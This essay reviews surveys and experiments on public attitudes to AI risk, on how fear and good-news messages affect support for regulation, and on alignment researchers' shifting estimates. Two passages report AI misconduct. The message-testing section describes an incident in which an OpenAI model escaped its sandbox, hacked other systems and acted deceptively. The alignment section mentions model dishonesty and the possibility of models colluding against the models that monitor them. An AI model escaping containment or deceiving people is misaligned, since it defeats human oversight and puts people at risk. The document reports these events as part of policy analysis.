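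The low ranking does not seem to come from a belief that extinction is impossible. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median person in a Chinese sample put it at 15%. But the median American said the chance would have to reach 30% before extinction should be the top priority.

Under the smoke-detector rule, a threshold of 30% would mean that failing to prevent extinction is only 2.3 times as bad as needlessly making its prevention the top priority (0.7 ÷ 0.3). Few people can believe that, so those who gave this threshold probably did not reach it by comparing the two mistakes. Coleman and colleagues tried to lower people's thresholds by first asking some of them about a risk to a city of one million. The median threshold fell from 20% to 9.5%, but people gave preventing extinction no higher priority than before. Training people for 10 to 15 minutes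 to multiply probabilities by consequences did not raise its priority either.

Few people think they can do much about extinction themselves. When Coleman and colleagues asked who could reduce the risk, people rated governments' ability at 5.8 out of 7 and typical citizens' at 3.0. In Witte's model, people who see a serious threat but nothing they can do about it tend to avoid the subject, so a warning about extinction has to include something an ordinary person can do.

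### Concern about AI in late 2026

Many Americans are worried about AI. In a September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC polling centre, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In another survey, 17% expected AI to be good for the country over the next decade and 42% expected it to be bad (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*).

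Because wording can strongly affect such results, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, though the size of the gap depended on the question.

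Gloom about AI does not seem to be universal. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). If negativity bias alone explained American opinion, people elsewhere should be gloomy too.

According to Gallup (2026), 47% of American adults under 30 now believe AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. The polls cannot show whether warnings, experience of AI or news of particular incidents caused the change.

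Views may also be dividing along party lines. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025 and found that almost equal shares of Democrats (49%) and Republicans (47%) put the risk to society at one of the two highest levels. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The questions differed, so some of the gap may come from the wording. But the AP-NORC poll also found a gap, as 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. If the division lasts, Americans may start to accept or reject news about AI according to their party, as Britons with firm views did with news about genetically modified food.

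People can worry about AI without ranking it high among the issues they care about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in various polls, about 60% of people said they worried about losing control of it. AI may rank higher by now. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that the data centres that power AI had become prominent in major midterm races.

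People also tend to see more danger for society than for themselves. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 49% chose one of the two highest levels of risk for society, but only 24% did so for themselves. This matters because fear appeals changed behaviour more reliably when they stressed the audience's own risk.

Worried voters also have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

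### Tests of warnings about AI

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction is the wrong danger to talk about to mobilise the public. Some of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure to reduce the risks of AI. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would be most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction.

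Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times across the survey, which makes the ranking fairly precise.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction scored lowest. Extinction ranked lowest or second-lowest among themes for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about children scored the most consistently. The average for mental health was pulled down by one unpopular message about a chatbot that worked well as a therapist until it made its user doubt reality.

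The survey ranks messages against one another but doesn't measure whether any of them works. It could produce the same ranking even if none of the 18 messages would lead anyone to sign a petition. All six themes were alarming, so it also can't show whether good news would have done better. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most popular theme might therefore attract attention but produce little collective action.

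Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score for extinction to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth, and paying less attention to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They think that a message as stark as the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, may catch people's attention and then make them dismiss it. They believe the nuclear film *The Day After* succeeded, and they explain this apparent exception by suggesting that many viewers could remember bombed cities. The ranking fits these explanations but does not test them.

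Search data give some support to the idea that people respond more to events than to expert warnings. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low afterwards. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

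A real incident may also make people more willing to believe in a catastrophe. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women rated their reactions to scripts about AI. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script supported its warning of catastrophe with statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

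Between the two rounds, the full extent of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became public. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story in the second script. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible.

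The comparison is suggestive, but focus groups are small and the rounds took place weeks apart. Engagious also changed the script in other ways, admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. These changes may explain some of the improvement. Still, the result fits the research on trust, in which single bad events had a particularly large effect. It also raises doubt about whether the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues still holds, since they collected their answers before the incident.

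Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants supported six policies, such as requiring companies to be able to switch AI off in a crisis. An advocate who wants only those policies may not need to mention extinction. Engagious nonetheless recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the incident, and finally discussing future catastrophes.

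This order is honest if the advocate cares about the present problems. But an advocate who talks about jobs only to win support for preventing extinction is hiding her main reason, and opponents could use that against her, as Gore's opponents did with his remark about over-representation.

Some critics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 Nature editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this concern in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, while a control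 group read none.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of 10, but the larger third experiment found no such drop. All groups in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than extinction.

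These results make it unlikely that an extinction headline crowds out readers' other worries. But the experiments do not test whether the same is true of governments and newsrooms. Critics were worried about these too, because their time is limited and a meeting on one danger can replace a meeting on another.

People who choose to hear the case for extinction risk at length may become more worried. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke about his book at Harvard for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys from before and after the event, in which respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies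 went largely unimpeded.

Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, with 29 raising their estimate and six lowering it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the topic before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

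The audience was already much more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey was 5%. People who avoid thoughts of death were unlikely to spend an evening on a book with that title, so the event is weak evidence about whether the title puts people off. It had no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. Some listeners may have given the answer they thought he wanted. The audience survey asked what people believed, but not whether they later acted on it.

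### Tests of good news about AI

In an earlier experiment, Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about catastrophic risks from AI. One article was frightening, one stressed promising efforts to reduce the risks, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. It increased the share who called the risk of extinction extremely high from 2% to 9%.

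All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think that regulation would work, which may explain part of the result. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most, and readers who felt more hopeful tended to support a pause less. Johanna warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone may have caused the differences.

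Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, compared good news with alarm on a much larger scale, surveying 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by an imaginary politician, except for a control group, which read nothing. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two.

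The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene, and whether people would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which were also optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The table shows how each statement changed the answers.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Would sign one of the petitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | down 2.6 points | down 3 points |
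| Balanced | up 4.0 points | down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | up 6.7 points | no clear change |

As advocates of alarm fear, the optimistic statement reduced demand for political action and lowered willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 2.3 percentage points from a baseline of 17%. The pessimistic statement increased demand for political action but, contrary to those advocates' hopes, did not make people more willing to sign any petition. The same gap between opinion and action appears in the climate experiments.

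The balanced statement is harder to interpret. It increased demand for intervention but made people less willing to sign a petition, mostly because fewer chose the optimistic one. An advocate who worries about AI would not mind losing those signatures. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, which fits the results for the optimistic and balanced statements but not the pessimistic one.

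People without a clear prior opinion accounted for the drop in willingness to sign. This agrees with the evidence on trust, where news most affected the undecided. It may also explain why good news had an effect here but no detectable average effect on Americans' support for climate policy. Opinions on climate are older and firmer, while only 24% of this survey's control group knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction.

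About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so when the survey gave them a link at the end. The researchers could not match those signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows only intentions. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer affected which policies people wanted.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested how good and bad news about AI's effect on the environment changes people's views of it. Some of the 2,142 American participants read that AI saves energy, others read that it consumes as much energy as whole countries, and a control group read nothing. Participants rated AI's environmental effect on a scale from -100 to +100. Compared with the control group, the good news raised ratings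 by 21 points and the bad news lowered them by 29.

Brodeur and colleagues found that positive and negative messages about AI had small effects on support for regulating AI companies. Support averaged 42 in the control group, on a scale from -100 to +100. The negative message raised it by 5.4 points, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.027). Support was 4.2 points lower among people who read the positive message, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.069), although the paper's summary says that the positive message lowered support. Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only a change in the direction the researchers had predicted. With the more common two-sided test, the negative message's effect would also just miss significance.

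The positive message had a larger effect on support for government subsidies, raising it by 15 points, possibly because it was about saving energy in buildings and the subsidies were for heating and cooling systems that use AI. The negative message, which was about AI in general, made people more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity, while the positive message did not make them more optimistic. That looks like negativity bias, but the messages' different subjects could also have caused it.

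Good news about AI can fail because people don't believe it. When Engagious tested a "techno-optimistic" script, participants rejected many of its claims about rapid improvements in health, food production and the economy. They did not accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an endlessly patient tutor for children. Engagious wrote the script to represent the opposing side while it was developing a case for safety rules, so a company that believed in these benefits might have argued for them better.

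The good news in these last three studies was about AI's claimed benefits. Johanna's hopeful article was closer to a progress report, since it described efforts to reduce the danger. Nobody seems to have tested how the public responds to hearing that researchers have already made AI safer, the news that advocates worried about complacency would have most reason to fear.

### Good news about alignment

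Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. In early 2026 several researchers said publicly that it was going better than they had expected, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* collected their reasons. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they acquire an understanding of human values that earlier researchers did not know how to teach. Progress has also been gradual, which lets researchers learn from failures instead of having to succeed the first time. Weaker models that people already trust can help monitor stronger ones.

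David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. For the new estimate, he assumed that alignment work would advance no further. Adrià Garriga-Alonso went further and left his job in AI safety in December 2025. He thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment research.

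Advocates of silence about progress expect this response, and the formula for motivation shows how it can happen. If the danger falls from 45% to 6.5%, about a seventh of what it was, someone's effort would have to make about seven times as much difference to keep her equally motivated. Garriga-Alonso thought that extra work of one kind would make hardly any difference. On that view leaving was sensible, though it was complacent if he was wrong. One resignation can't show how researchers in general respond to good news, and he was responding to years of technical evidence rather than to a cheerful headline.

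Other researchers accepted much of the good news and still argued for more work. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman, and that "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research thought that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, which in the formula means that effort still makes a large difference. He had written that the risk could fall to 7% if governments cooperated and invested heavily in safety.

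Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, thought that safe AI was possible but that companies would not build it without regulation. Transformer pointed out that even a 5% chance of extinction would make AI one of the greatest dangers humanity faces. That estimate could still weaken the case for urgency with the public, because the median American surveyed by Coleman and colleagues said extinction would need a probability of 30% to be the top priority. Dalrymple's estimate used to be above that figure and is now far below it.

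Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post by an alignment researcher, follows Hans Rosling's advice to report both the direction of a trend and its current level. The good news is that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, and that models have shown little sign of colluding, so people can use some models to monitor others. The bad news is that alignment has not improved fast enough to match the rising stakes and that governments are unprepared, so readers are unlikely to conclude that the work is finished.

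None of these researchers calls for holding back good news about alignment, and the field seems to have had no case like the requests to delay the maternal mortality study. Dalrymple, Garriga-Alonso and the blog post's author all published their optimistic views. People who fear complacency have responded publicly by arguing that the remaining problems are harder.

That does not rule out private reluctance, which nobody has measured. Some researchers also have a reason to emphasise good news, because companies that sell AI benefit when the public thinks it is safe. Leike, who works for such a company, was among those who warned that the problem remained unsolved. Transformer reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

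The optimism of early 2026 also came before the Hugging Face incident. One escape does not show that a lower estimate of extinction risk was wrong, since a model can break out of a test without threatening humanity. But people who had heard only the good news would have had reason to feel misled, while those who had also read the blog post's list of unsolved problems, including dishonesty in models, would have been less surprised.

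### Opposition to data centres and the response of policymakers

Worries about AI reached the midterm elections partly through data centres. In November 2026, some Americans could vote on ballot measures against them.

Fear of extinction probably explains little of the opposition to data centres. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of people supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Asked for their biggest concern, 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses.

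Ballot measures, like those on the nuclear freeze, give people a specific thing to do on a fixed date. A voter who thinks a typical citizen can do little about extinction can still help block a building in her own town. This fits the advice to connect warnings to people's own lives and to an action that could succeed.

Blocking a data centre may do little to reduce the risk of extinction. A company can build elsewhere, and a rule about water use does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous behaviour. Advocates who worry about extinction may find allies among opponents of data centres, but they can't assume that these allies will support an international agreement on advanced AI.

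*Big bang, low bar* notes that discussion of human extinction from AI reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Soon afterwards, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. But its committee also said that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks and that there were no early-warning indicators for them.

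In the United States, some of the strongest calls for caution now come from the industry. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of companies developing the most advanced models want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Trump has resisted because he fears that China would gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, however, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.
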